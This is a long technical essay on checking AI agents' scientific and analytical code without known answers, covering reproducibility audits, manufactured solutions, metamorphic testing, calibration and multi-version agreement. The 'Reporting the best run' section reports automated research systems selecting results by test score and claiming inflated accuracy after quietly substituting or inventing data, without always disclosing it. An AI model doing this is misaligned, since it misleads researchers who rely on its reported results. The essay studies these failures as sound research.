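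The best combination of model and agent software got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". More than 80% of its coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence intervals. These figures exclude the roughly one in five coefficients it failed to produce. Repeated runs of two other systems earned similar grades for most tables, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs.

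Kohler and colleagues used another AI agent to trace the errors, and it attributed the largest share to mismatches between a paper and its code, typically because the paper's description was incomplete. One paper, for example, included no explanation of how its data recorded party membership. One agent guessed that code 100 meant Democrats, while another correctly guessed 200. Problems with the data can be a bigger obstacle than missing details. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an agent reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims from 20 papers. A model-assisted review attributed 59.8% of the failures to problems with the data and only 11.2% to insufficient specification.

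Somebody could look up the party code, but *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found harder cases in astronomy. Wang and colleagues audited 13 papers from *Nature* with AI agents and a human expert, and concluded that 11 contained at least one ambiguity that forced a reader to make a choice before reaching the published number. Their notes list missing priors, unexplained rules for removing outliers, and missing criteria for when a calculation should stop. They warn that some entries may be artefacts of converting the papers to text, so 11 of 13 is a rough figure, and an ambiguity does not mean that a paper is wrong.

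Wang and colleagues looked more closely at another paper, from *The Astrophysical Journal*, which put the spread of an old population of stars around the centre of the Milky Way at about 2.7 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). They identified three reasonable ways to select the stars, two ways to treat the sky near the galaxy's plane, and a choice of whether to correct a small bias in the telescope's distance measurements. The 12 combinations gave answers from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one came close to the published value.

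The agents had read the size of the correction in the paper, but they did not connect it with the later calculation until the 12 results showed how much it mattered. An experienced astronomer might have made the connection immediately. Wang and colleagues do not name the models they used, so it is unclear whether current models would also miss the connection.

### Correct answer, wrong mechanism

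Matching a published number does not show that the agent understood it. In the ICML workshop paper *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) asked coding agents to find a way to tell muons from electrons in a simulated light detector buried in ice. One reliable method is to measure the fraction of light that arrives within about a billionth of a second of the first flash. This fraction is higher for muons, because they send a sharp burst of early light towards the detector.

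Three of the five agents given an open-ended version of the task had nearly the right idea. They measured the fraction of light arriving in the first 20% to 25% of each event's own duration. When the particle passed 10 metres from the detector, this fraction separated electrons (0.92) from muons (0.69) well. The electron events contained about eight times as much light, so a few stray late arrivals stretched their duration and pushed most of the light into the first quarter. The agents instead attributed the difference to electrons producing a sharper burst. At 25 metres, where both particles left only a few flashes, the two fractions were equal. With a fixed window of one nanosecond, the order at 10 metres reversed, to 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

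Eulig found this pattern in four of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and three of eight with two Gemini 2.5 models. In each of these runs, the result held where the agent tested it but rested on false physics. All the runs used a single simulation and one person classified them, so the counts show that the failure exists but not how common it is.

A second version of the prompt required agents to plan their plots and challenge their own conclusions. All five then calculated some form of early fraction, which was the right quantity, but four used windows of 5 to 200 nanoseconds. These windows were too wide and blurred the burst, so the four agents dropped the method as too weak.

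### Reporting the best run

An agent can also run many analyses and report the most flattering one. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. Machine-learning researchers normally choose between methods using training and validation data, and keep a separate test set for one final evaluation. If they choose by test score instead, the chosen method's score may be partly due to luck.

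For each project, Luo and colleagues took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best experiment in training and validation had the worst test score, and asked each system to choose again. Agent Laboratory chose the experiment that was best in training and validation 78.5% of the time before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist v2, the rate fell from 82% to 31.5%, and it chose the worst one 49% of the time, having never done so before. Both systems were using test scores to decide which result to carry forward.

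The same tests exposed unreported changes to the data. The researchers had deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, which should have limited accuracy to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three runs, after using a subset of the data or inventing its own, and its papers did not always disclose this. An AI auditor that saw only the finished papers was 51% accurate at detecting four kinds of flaw, no better than chance, but 74% accurate when it had the logs and code.

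NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* went further than the paper, reporting Shah as saying that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. The paper documents invented datasets, but it found no evidence that the systems deliberately chose flattering metrics. The selection occurs because both systems give test scores to the component that ranks experiments, a flaw that developers can remove. These 2025 versions also ran on models that are now well out of date.

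### Does a precise specification solve the problem?

Some of this evidence suggests that the remedy is better specifications. When Eulig gave agents the definition of the early-light fraction, all five calculated it correctly, chose a suitable window and noticed where it became unreliable. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's written method for the red-card data, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's estimate. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* argues that the original code is already a complete specification, because it resolves whatever the text leaves open. On this view, implementing a judgement is an ordinary programming task once somebody has written it down.

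The opposing view is that writing down the modelling choices is itself the scientific work. None of Eulig's five open-ended agents found a reliable timing method, though the same model could use one without trouble. Wang and colleagues likewise suggest that finding a parameter may be easier than understanding why it belongs in a particular calculation. Fa and Culjak go further, arguing that analysis alone can't settle which model is right. A programmer can eliminate wrong versions of a program by testing them, but an analyst who keeps revising a model of the same data mostly adds plausible explanations that only a new experiment can rule out.

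The two views are compatible if they concern different stages. A specification lets us test an implementation, but it can be precise and wrong. Someone could have specified the flawed window in Eulig's experiment exactly. Every program that followed the specification would have passed, but the explanation of why the window worked would still have been false. In training, a detailed specification can therefore produce a reliable reward for coding skill while teaching the model little about choosing the method.

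Whether a task can have one right result depends on what information is missing. A codebook settles which number means Democrats. Physics supports correcting a known bias in a telescope. Dollar volume and share volume measure different things, so the question needs to specify which one is meant. The coating example is harder to resolve because the data cannot show whether the 17 °C reading was a fault or a real effect. The lab could test more brackets, but a benchmark built on the existing ten would have to accept more than one answer.

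### Grading a range of results

The simplest approach is to accept any value between the lowest and highest defensible estimates, which for the coating are 1.4 and 4.8 °C. But a program with a bug can also produce a value in that range. One that accidentally skipped the last two brackets would output 2.4 °C and pass.

A stricter grader could require the program to declare its choices, then compare its output with the reference result for those choices. A program that declares that it applies the notebook exclusion and uses no prior would have to return 4.8 °C, within a narrow tolerance. The grader could then test the arithmetic in the ordinary way and decide separately which choices are acceptable.

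Gao and Xiao have built most of the tools needed for this, though they use them to examine published papers rather than to grade agents. One agent lists the possible choices in a study, a second rejects the invalid ones, a third runs a selection of the remaining combinations, and a fourth reviews the code. They applied this procedure to ten papers, at a median cost of $56 per paper, and obtained 1,755 estimates. For one paper, every combination gave an effect in the published direction, but only 30% were also statistically significant at the usual threshold. For two others, no combination supported the published conclusion at that threshold. A grader could use these percentages to mark down an agent that states a conclusion more confidently than the alternative analyses justify.

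The method depends on a good list of choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that about a third of the 1,120 choices recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs did not fit the list prepared in advance, and at least one unlisted choice changed a conclusion. Agents may also overlook methods people use. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated change over time by fitting a straight-line trend, perhaps because the instructions favoured it. In the earlier finance study, 58% of the human teams had calculated relative changes instead. A grader that accepted only the agents' methods would have rejected the approach most human teams took.

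## What can be checked when the right answer is unknown?

A grader can calculate a reference result for each version of the coating analysis, because the arithmetic takes only a few lines. The engine bracket has no such reference, even if the engineer writes down every modelling choice. The engineer can still use partial checks, which don't need a reference. A program that fails a sound check is wrong, but one that passes may still have faults, and different checks miss different kinds of fault.

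### Manufactured solutions

Once a heated bar has settled to a steady temperature, the heat equation reduces to

$$-u''(x) = f(x)$$

Here $u$ is the temperature at position $x$, $u''$ is its second derivative, and $f$ is the heat supplied at each point, in suitable units. A solver calculates $u$ from $f$ and the temperatures at the two ends. For more complicated equations, people may be unable to find $u$ on paper. But calculating $f$ from $u$ only requires differentiation, so a tester can choose $u$ first and then work out the matching $f$, as some benchmark builders do.

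Take $u = \sin(\pi x)$ on a bar running from $x=0$ to $x=1$. Differentiating twice gives

$$f(x) = -u''(x) = \pi^2\sin(\pi x)$$

The tester gives the solver this $f$, sets both end temperatures to zero, and compares the output with $\sin(\pi x)$. Engineers call this the method of manufactured solutions. The chosen answer doesn't have to be physically realistic, because the program solves the same equations either way.

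*Code-Verification Techniques for Hypersonic Reacting Flows in Thermochemical Nonequilibrium* (2020) used manufactured solutions to test features of a flow code that the available exact solutions don't cover. *OpenSBLI* (2016) applied the method to automatically generated solvers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a language model partly for how well its results satisfied the equation being solved, and used manufactured solutions to help check the example solvers the model learned from.

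The chosen function determines which faults the test can catch, and $\sin(\pi x)$ is a poor choice. It is zero at both ends, so a program that ignores the end temperatures and always uses zero would pass. It is symmetrical, so a program that reads the heat source backwards would pass too. Because $f$ is just $\pi^2$ times $u$, a program could also get a perfect score by dividing $f$ by $\pi^2$ without solving the equation, a shortcut similar to those Linghu and Wang found. If $e^x$ were added to the function, all three programs would fail. Roy recommends smooth functions, such as sines and exponentials, whose derivatives don't vanish. He also advises keeping the terms of the equation similar in size, since a large term can hide a mistake in a small one.

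### Convergence order

The tester could simply set a tolerance for the difference from $\sin(\pi x)$, but it is more informative to measure how quickly the error shrinks on finer grids. When the spacing $h$ is small enough, the error of most methods is close to $Ch^p$, where $C$ is a constant and $p$ is the order of accuracy. Halving the spacing divides this by $2^p$, so

$$p = \log_2\frac{\text{error at } h}{\text{error at } h/2}$$

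The usual scheme for this equation, which estimates $u''$ from a point and its two neighbours, has a theoretical order of 2. A correct solver gives these errors for $\sin(\pi x)$:

| Spacing | Largest error | Observed order |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.05303 | |
| 1/8 | 0.01295 | 2.03 |
| 1/16 | 0.003219 | 2.01 |
| 1/32 | 0.000804 | 2.00 |

Suppose another solver using the same scheme gives an error of 0.040 on one grid and 0.020 when the spacing is halved. Its observed order is $\log_2 2 = 1$ instead of 2, which points to a fault. An off-by-one bug at the boundary would have this effect. If the program sets the temperature to zero one grid point in from the end, its value there is wrong by $\sin(\pi h)$, or about $\pi h$. That is about 0.04 with 80 grid cells and 0.02 with 160. A grader with a tolerance of 0.05 would accept both outputs.

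Salari and Knupp argue in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* that the method can identify any coding mistake that affects the order of accuracy. A mistake that only slows the program down, or that is in an option the test never turns on, leaves the order unchanged. Roy ranks checking the order of accuracy as the most rigorous of four ways to verify code. The others are checking that the error shrinks at all, checking that it is small, and asking an expert whether the output looks right.

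Correct programs sometimes fail the order test. The grid may be too coarse for the formula to hold, or rounding error may obscure the discretisation error that the test measures. Roy advises keeping rounding and iterative error at least 100 times smaller than the discretisation error. *OpenSBLI* tested schemes with orders from 2 to 12 and found an anomaly in the twelfth-order results, which probably arose because the error had reached the limit of the computer's precision.

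Engineers can also estimate the order without an exact solution, by running the program on three grids. If each result $U$ equals the exact solution plus an error of $Ch^p$, subtracting one result from another removes the exact solution:

$$p = \log_2\frac{U_h - U_{h/2}}{U_{h/2} - U_{h/4}}$$

Suppose the bracket simulation gives 202, 190 and 187 °C on three grids, each with half the spacing of the one before. The differences are 12 and 3 °C, a ratio of 4, so the order of convergence is 2. If the pattern continues, the result will approach 186 °C, so the 187 °C result contains about 1 °C of discretisation error. That is far too little to explain why the sensor on the prototype read 196 °C.

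This version of the test shows that the results converge, but not that they converge to the right answer. Suppose a stray factor of 2 makes the program solve $-2u'' = f$. In the $\sin(\pi x)$ test, it gives temperatures of 0.52651, 0.50648 and 0.50161 at the middle of the bar, where the correct value is 1. The three-grid formula gives an order of 2.04, so the program passes. Comparing these temperatures with the manufactured solution reveals the fault, because the error stays near 0.5 on every grid.

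Passing either version doesn't show that a particular grid is fine enough. The upwind scheme for the polluted river has a theoretical order of 1. A correct implementation would therefore pass the test, even though its peak concentration was far too low on the grid in that example.

### Conservation laws and limiting cases

Physical laws provide checks that don't need an exact solution. If both ends of a bar are insulated and nothing heats or cools it, the total heat in the bar cannot change. The earlier program that held an insulated end at its starting temperature would fail this check.

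Many other faults would not show up. The table shows four programs each taking one time step on a five-cell bar that starts with 100 units of heat in the middle cell.

| Program | Heat in each cell after one step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0, 10, 80, 10, 0 | 100 |
| Diffusivity four times too large | 0, 40, 20, 40, 0 | 100 |
| Moves heat only to the right | 0, 0, 80, 20, 0 | 100 |
| Does nothing | 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 | 100 |

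All four conserve heat exactly. A program that takes from one cell whatever it adds to the next keeps the total heat constant, even if it moves the wrong amount.

Heat should also spread equally in both directions, which rules out the program that only moves it right. After a long time, every cell should hold 20 units, which rules out the program that does nothing. This second check uses a limiting case, a situation in which the problem becomes simple enough that we know the answer.

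The program with the wrong diffusivity passes both checks. To catch the error, the tester needs a check that depends on the size of the diffusivity. For example, if distance is measured in cell widths, theory predicts that the heat's mean squared distance from the middle will be 0.2 after one step, but this program gives 0.8.

A limiting case can also be so simple that it removes the part of the equation that needs testing. Roy gives the example of fluid between two parallel plates, one of which is moving. The fluid's speed changes linearly from one plate to the other, so its second derivative is zero, and so is the diffusion term that depends on it. A program could therefore multiply that term by any wrong constant and still get the right answer.

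### Metamorphic relations

Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's output changes as expected when the tester changes its input. The rule relating the two changes is called a metamorphic relation. For example, $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x$ for every $x$, so a tester who doesn't know the value of $\sin 1.234$ can still check that a sine program gives the same output for 1.234 and $\pi - 1.234$. A program that treats radians as degrees would fail this test.

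A program that mistakenly calculates $\sin 3x$ instead of $\sin x$ would pass tests of $\sin(x+2\pi)=\sin x$, $\sin(-x)=-\sin x$ and $\sin^2 x+\sin^2(\pi/2-x)=1$. But it would fail a test of the limiting case in which $\sin x$ is almost equal to $x$ when $x$ is small. Combining different kinds of check can therefore be more useful than adding similar ones.

Rotating an isolated molecule should not change its energy, because the energy depends on the distances between its atoms, not on the direction it faces. Suppose a program leaves out the $z$ coordinate when it calculates those distances. It would still give the right energy for a flat molecule lying in the $xy$ plane, so a test against a known value could pass. Turning the molecule on its edge would reveal the fault, because some of the calculated distances would shrink and the calculated energy would change. Rotation would not reveal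 a wrong constant for the strength of attraction, because the program would give the same wrong energy in every orientation. *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application* (2020) proposes using physical symmetries in the same way to test ocean models.

Some relations between a program's outputs are inequalities. Chen, Feng and Tse (2002), in *Metamorphic Testing of Programs on Partial Differential Equations*, tested a program that calculates the temperature across a square plate from its edge temperatures. They added a fault that could make the program stop improving its guess too early. Tests with equal or symmetrical edge temperatures didn't reveal the fault, so they compared results from different grids. If every finer grid is at least as accurate as the last, a coarse grid's result cannot lie between the results of two finer grids. The faulty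 program broke this rule at four of the nine points they checked, where its errors were only 0.2% to 0.7%.

A better-chosen special case could have caught the fault too. The exact temperature at the centre of a square plate is the average of its four edge temperatures, which was 190 in this test. The faulty program gave 188.66 on the finest grid.

### How many faults does metamorphic testing find?

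To measure how well a set of relations detects faults, researchers add faults to a program on purpose, usually with a tool that makes small edits such as changing a plus sign to a minus. They then count how many of the faulty versions violate at least one relation.

| Program | Faults added | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray scattering analysis | 212 | 191 (90%) |
| Simulation of light in body tissue | 150 | 135 (90%) |
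| Genetic algorithm | 182 | 147 (81%) |
| Gene-network simulator and DNA sequence matcher | 12 | 12 (100%) |

Kanewala and Chen report the first two results in *Metamorphic Testing*. In the X-ray study, they also showed the faulty versions' outputs to experts in the field, who could not tell that anything was wrong. *Systematic Testing of Genetic Algorithms* (2018) reports the result for the genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly selects and modifies candidate solutions. Relations for individual functions caught 57% of its faults and relations for the whole program caught 63%. Together they caught 81%, so each kind caught some faults that the other missed. One relation also revealed a real mistake in the program, which favoured candidates with high scores when low scores were better.

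The perfect result in the last row, from *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2009), is less impressive than it looks. Nine of the 12 faults were in GNLab, the gene-network simulator. All nine faulty versions violated the rule that adding a link of zero strength between two genes should change nothing. But the original program violated it too, so the violations don't show that the test found the added faults. Four of the ten relations for GNLab detected none of the faults.

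Small edits are also unlike many of the mistakes scientists worry about, such as choosing an unsuitable numerical method. In *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 small programs faults that changed their scientific behaviour, for instance by breaking a conservation law. On a scale where 1 means catching every fault, relations designed for the relevant type of fault scored 0.275 on average, and other relations scored 0.061. These scores are for one type of relation at a time, so they are not directly comparable with the percentages in the table. However, only about 5% of the faults overlapped with those a standard editing tool produced, so a 90% detection rate for small edits is weak evidence of how many deeper mistakes would be caught.

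Detection also depends on the tolerance. *Examining random and designed tests to detect code mistakes in scientific software* points out that some coding mistakes cause little or no error in the output. A test with a tolerance loose enough to allow for rounding may miss them.

### Simulation-based calibration

A statistical program often produces a range of plausible values instead of a single number. Many scientists use a sampler, which combines a prior with data and draws values from the resulting distribution, called the posterior. Talts and colleagues proposed a way to test samplers in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018). It works as follows:

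1. Draw a value from the prior and treat it as the truth.
2. Use the model to simulate data from that value.
3. Run the sampler on the simulated data to get, say, 99 draws.
4. Count how many draws are below the true value. This count is the true value's rank.
5. Repeat the procedure many times and plot the ranks.

If the sampler is correct, the true value behaves like one more draw from the same posterior. It is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 99 sampled values when they are sorted, so each rank from 0 to 99 should occur about 1% of the time.

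Suppose an error in the coating analysis makes the draws only half as spread out as they should be. The true value will then lie near or beyond the edge of the draws too often. In 1,000 repeats with a bell-shaped posterior, about 260 ranks would fall in the lowest tenth and another 260 in the highest, instead of 100 in each. Draws that are too spread out produce a hump in the middle of the rank distribution, as *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) explains.

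The ranks can reveal problems that a simpler test misses. *Generative Modeling* (2025) tested an approximate method for estimating the parameters of an Ebola model. The method's uncertainty intervals contained the true values about as often as they should, but the ranks for at least three parameters were not uniform.

A sampler that ignores the data and draws from the prior will pass the basic test, because the true value also came from the prior. The tester can catch it by ranking a quantity that depends on the data, such as how well each value fits the data. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) examines how the choice of quantity affects which faults the test can detect.

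A sampler may also get two parameters right individually but miss the relationship between them. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reports uniform ranks for each parameter over 999 simulations but cautions that this doesn't rule out this error. *Discriminative calibration* (2023) proposes training a classifier to distinguish correct from incorrect posteriors, partly because ranks cover only one parameter at a time.

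### Why these checks can't show that the equation is right

Suppose a real bar loses heat to the air along its sides, but the programmer left this out of the equation. The tester would derive the manufactured heat source from the same incomplete equation, so the solver would pass with an order of 2. It would also pass the conservation check, because it conserves heat that the real bar loses. Simulation-based calibration has the same limitation, because the tester simulates the data from the model under test.

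These checks are therefore forms of verification. *Verification of BOUT++ by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2016), which tests a plasma simulation code, describes verification as "a purely mathematical exercise". Validation would require measurements of a real bar.

Metamorphic relations are a partial exception, because a tester can base them on knowledge of the subject instead of the program's specification. In GNLab, for example, the developer had converted the strength $w$ of a link into a parameter $K = 2000 - 1950|w|$, where a smaller $K$ means a stronger influence. A zero-strength link therefore had a $K$ of 2000, which still allowed one gene to influence the other slightly. The code followed the formula correctly, but the formula was wrong. Chen and colleagues observe that tests derived from the specification alone might have missed this. However, the relation could only rule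 that formula out, because many other formulas give a zero-strength link no effect, and the test can't show which of them describes real genes.

### Can AI choose the right checks?

The code for most of these checks is short, and software can do the differentiation for a manufactured solution. Knowing which properties a correct program must have is harder. Kanewala and Bieman describe listing the relations as a critical first task in metamorphic testing.

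An invariant, a property that should stay the same, usually holds only under certain conditions. Total heat is constant in an insulated bar, but not in one with an end held at a fixed temperature. The amount of pollutant in a river is constant only if none of it decays, evaporates or flows out of the simulated stretch. Rotating a molecule can change its energy if there is an electric field around it. An AI model that tests programs against an invariant that doesn't hold will reject correct ones, and a coding agent that trusts the test may break working code to pass it.

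Li and colleagues show that a correct numerical program can also violate a relation that holds for the original equations, because it solves a discretised version of them that satisfies the relation only approximately. The tester then has to judge whether a small violation is a fault or an expected numerical error.

*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) automates several classical checks for users who lack the expertise to apply them, but the resulting error bounds hold only if an AI-written specification of the problem is correct. Hamdi and colleagues also found that a model that writes both a program and its tests can make the same mistake in both.

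*BioTester* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluated AI-written tests by adding 2,441 small faults to functions from 18 bioinformatics projects. When asked directly for tests, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and now outdated model, caught 57% of the faults. The BioTester system caught 85%. It retrieved relevant passages from scientific papers, had the model write its own version of each function, and compared the two versions' outputs. Most of the gain may have come from comparing versions rather than from the papers, since another method that compared several AI-written versions caught 78%. These figures are approximate, because some published scores are impossible for a single run, such as 0.875 for a project with four faults.

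The researchers then ran BioTester on 194 real bioinformatics tools, and it flagged 777 functions. They classified only 80 of these as clear departures from what the function was meant to do. Another 354 mainly involved unusual or invalid inputs. In the remaining 343, the tool and the AI-written version took different approaches that might both be acceptable, so BioTester may have treated a modelling choice as a requirement.

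## Does agreement between independent programs show that they are right?

BioTester compares two versions of each function, which is close to a remedy that Weyuker proposed for human teams in 1982. If two programs written for the same job give different answers to the same input, we can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the right answer.

Running several such programs side by side is called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), give the example of the Airbus A310, where two programs controlled the wing's slats and flaps. The system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. This use relies only on disagreement being a sign of error. Some advocates went further and proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and treating the output as correct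 whenever they agreed. The safety of that method depends on how often both versions give the same wrong output.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose two programs are each right in 70% of cases. The chance that an agreed answer is right is

$$\frac{P(\text{both right})}{P(\text{both right}) + P(\text{both wrong, with the same value})}$$

If two programs are each right in 70% of cases and fail independently, both are right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. In that 9%, they agree only if they produce the same wrong value.

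| How the programs fail | They agree | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, never with the same wrong value | 49% | 100% |
| Independently, always with the same wrong value | 58% | 84% |
| On the same cases, with the same wrong value | 100% | 70% |

In the last row, the programs agree most often, but an answer they agree on is 70% likely to be right, the same as an answer from a single program. A high rate of agreement is therefore not, by itself, a reason to trust the answer.

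Programs that answer yes or no have only one possible wrong answer, so they can't do better than the middle row if they fail independently. A simulation can output any of billions of numbers, so two unrelated bugs are unlikely to produce the same wrong temperature for the engine bracket. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence of correctness for scientific code, provided that the tolerance is tight and the bugs are unrelated.

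### Nine seismic packages

Oil companies look for deposits by sending sound waves into the ground and processing the echoes. In the early 1990s, competing firms had each independently written confidential software for this. *The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) compared nine of these programs, each about 750,000 lines long. All nine processed the same data, following a 46-page document that specified the order of the steps and every adjustable setting. Hatton compared the outputs after each of 14 published algorithms, with each step's output used as input to the next.

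| Point in the processing | Typical difference between packages |
|---|---|
| After reading the data | 0.001% |
| Fourth comparison | About 8% |
| Sixth to tenth comparisons | About 30% to 100% |
| After a data-compression step | About 20% |
| Final output | About 100% |

The packages' results agreed to six significant figures at the start but only one by the end, and geologists needed two or three. Experienced geologists confirmed that the nine final images supported different conclusions about the rock. Hatton warns that such a difference could put a $20 million well in the wrong place.

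When one package ran on different computers, its outputs agreed to about four significant figures, so hardware and compilers were not the main cause of the disagreement between packages. Some of that disagreement could still be harmless, because two correct programs can approximate the same formula differently. Better evidence for bugs came when the researchers reported discrepancies to the developers. They did this several times, with different packages, and each time the developers found a fault whose repair removed the discrepancy. Some outputs were also shifted by one or two time steps, which is typical of an off-by-one error. Hatton corrected for those shifts before calculating the differences.

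Different packages were furthest from the rest at different steps, so no single package could have served as the reference solution. Disagreement was two to seven times worse for another set of algorithms, which were proprietary and whose definitions left more room for interpretation. Part of that gap may reflect modelling choices, like those on which human teams analysing one dataset differed, but comparing outputs can't show how much.

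### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Hatton could measure disagreement but not how often the packages agreed on a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson had designed their experiment to find out how often programs fail together. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

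Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. Each program output 241 yes-or-no values, so any two programs that got the same value wrong also agreed on it.

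Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision, slightly different angles near 0° can appear equal because the cosine barely changes there. Programs with this fault failed 71 to 206 times each, but two or more of them failed on the same test only eight times. Some programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of 0° and forgot 180°. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those tests. A shared misconception can therefore cause many overlapping failures or few, depending on the surrounding code.

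The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that it is useless. Some proponents of the method criticized the work, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds to them.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million further tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of that expected number comes from one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the expected number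 would be about 31, so the ratio of 429 to 115 understates how much the other programs' failures overlapped.

Most of the overlap came from a geometric misconception. Under the specification, programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but the circle through them has a radius of 5.05. Programs written by different agents in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

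Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs. The average fell from 387 failures per million to 131. No group failed more than 419 times, so voting removed the worst individual faults. But at least 5% of the groups failed 419 times, because two or more of their programs shared the circle mistake and outvoted any correct one.

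### Incoherence as a lower bound on error

Disagreement can also show how unreliable a model is on a task. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, ask a model to write the same program several times. They define incoherence, $I$, as the probability that two of these programs, chosen at random, give different outputs for a random input. The error, $E$, is the probability that one such program gives the wrong output. When two outputs differ, at least one is wrong, so

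$$I \le P(\text{first wrong}) + P(\text{second wrong}) = 2E$$

The error is therefore at least half the incoherence. If pairs of programs disagree on 30% of inputs, the model's programs are wrong on at least 15% of them. Calculating this lower bound doesn't require right answers, but incoherence gives no matching upper bound. For the three rows of the agreement table, where the true error is always 30%, this method would give lower bounds of 25.5%, 21% and 0%.

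Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two collections of short, general Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval, with ten programs per task and 1,000 generated inputs. Incoherence was above zero for 69% of the MBPP tasks and 66% of the HumanEval tasks on which a model made errors. For GPT-4o on MBPP, this detection rate rose from 72% with ten programs to 81% with 50. When all the programs for a task agreed, the average error was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks.

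The method gave no false alarms, but that guarantee holds only if every input has exactly one correct output. Scientific code often has more than one acceptable output. The bracket simulation, for example, gave 190 °C on one grid and 187 °C on a finer one without any bug. Before treating disagreement as proof of error, a tester would have to set a tolerance for such differences and specify the modelling choices.

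### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Ten programs from one model are likely to share its misunderstandings, so an obvious improvement is to use different models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. Taking the majority answer of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the figure was only 24%. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference.

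In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies answer questions separately. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a unanimous answer was right 99.5% of the time. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was right only 77% of the time. The GPQA figure is rough, because the percentages imply that the models were unanimous on only about 26 of 198 questions. Six of those answers were marked wrong, but two of the six were correct answers in an unexpected format.

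The other four are examples of shared scientific mistakes. When asked how many revolutions a particle makes in a type of accelerator, all four models made the same assumption and answered 2,500, but the answer key had 3,536. In a chemistry question, all four gave an energy per mole, but the key had it per gram. Asking for a number did not prevent either mistake, because models that follow the same convention get the same number.

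Larger surveys also find that models share errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and found that pairs chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. The excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing patterns differed most. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a legal question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Multiple-choice questions exaggerate the problem because they offer only a few ways to be wrong.

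It is unclear whether better models will share fewer mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. Neither result covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### When every program falls into the same trap

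None of these experiments measured how often models make the same mistake in scientific code, but earlier examples suggest how it could happen. Two programmers who copy the textbook formula for $(1-\cos x)/x^2$ will both get 0 at $x = 10^{-8}$. Two who use the first-order upwind scheme on the same grid for the polluted river will both put the peak concentration at about 53% of its true value, and their results will agree to many digits.

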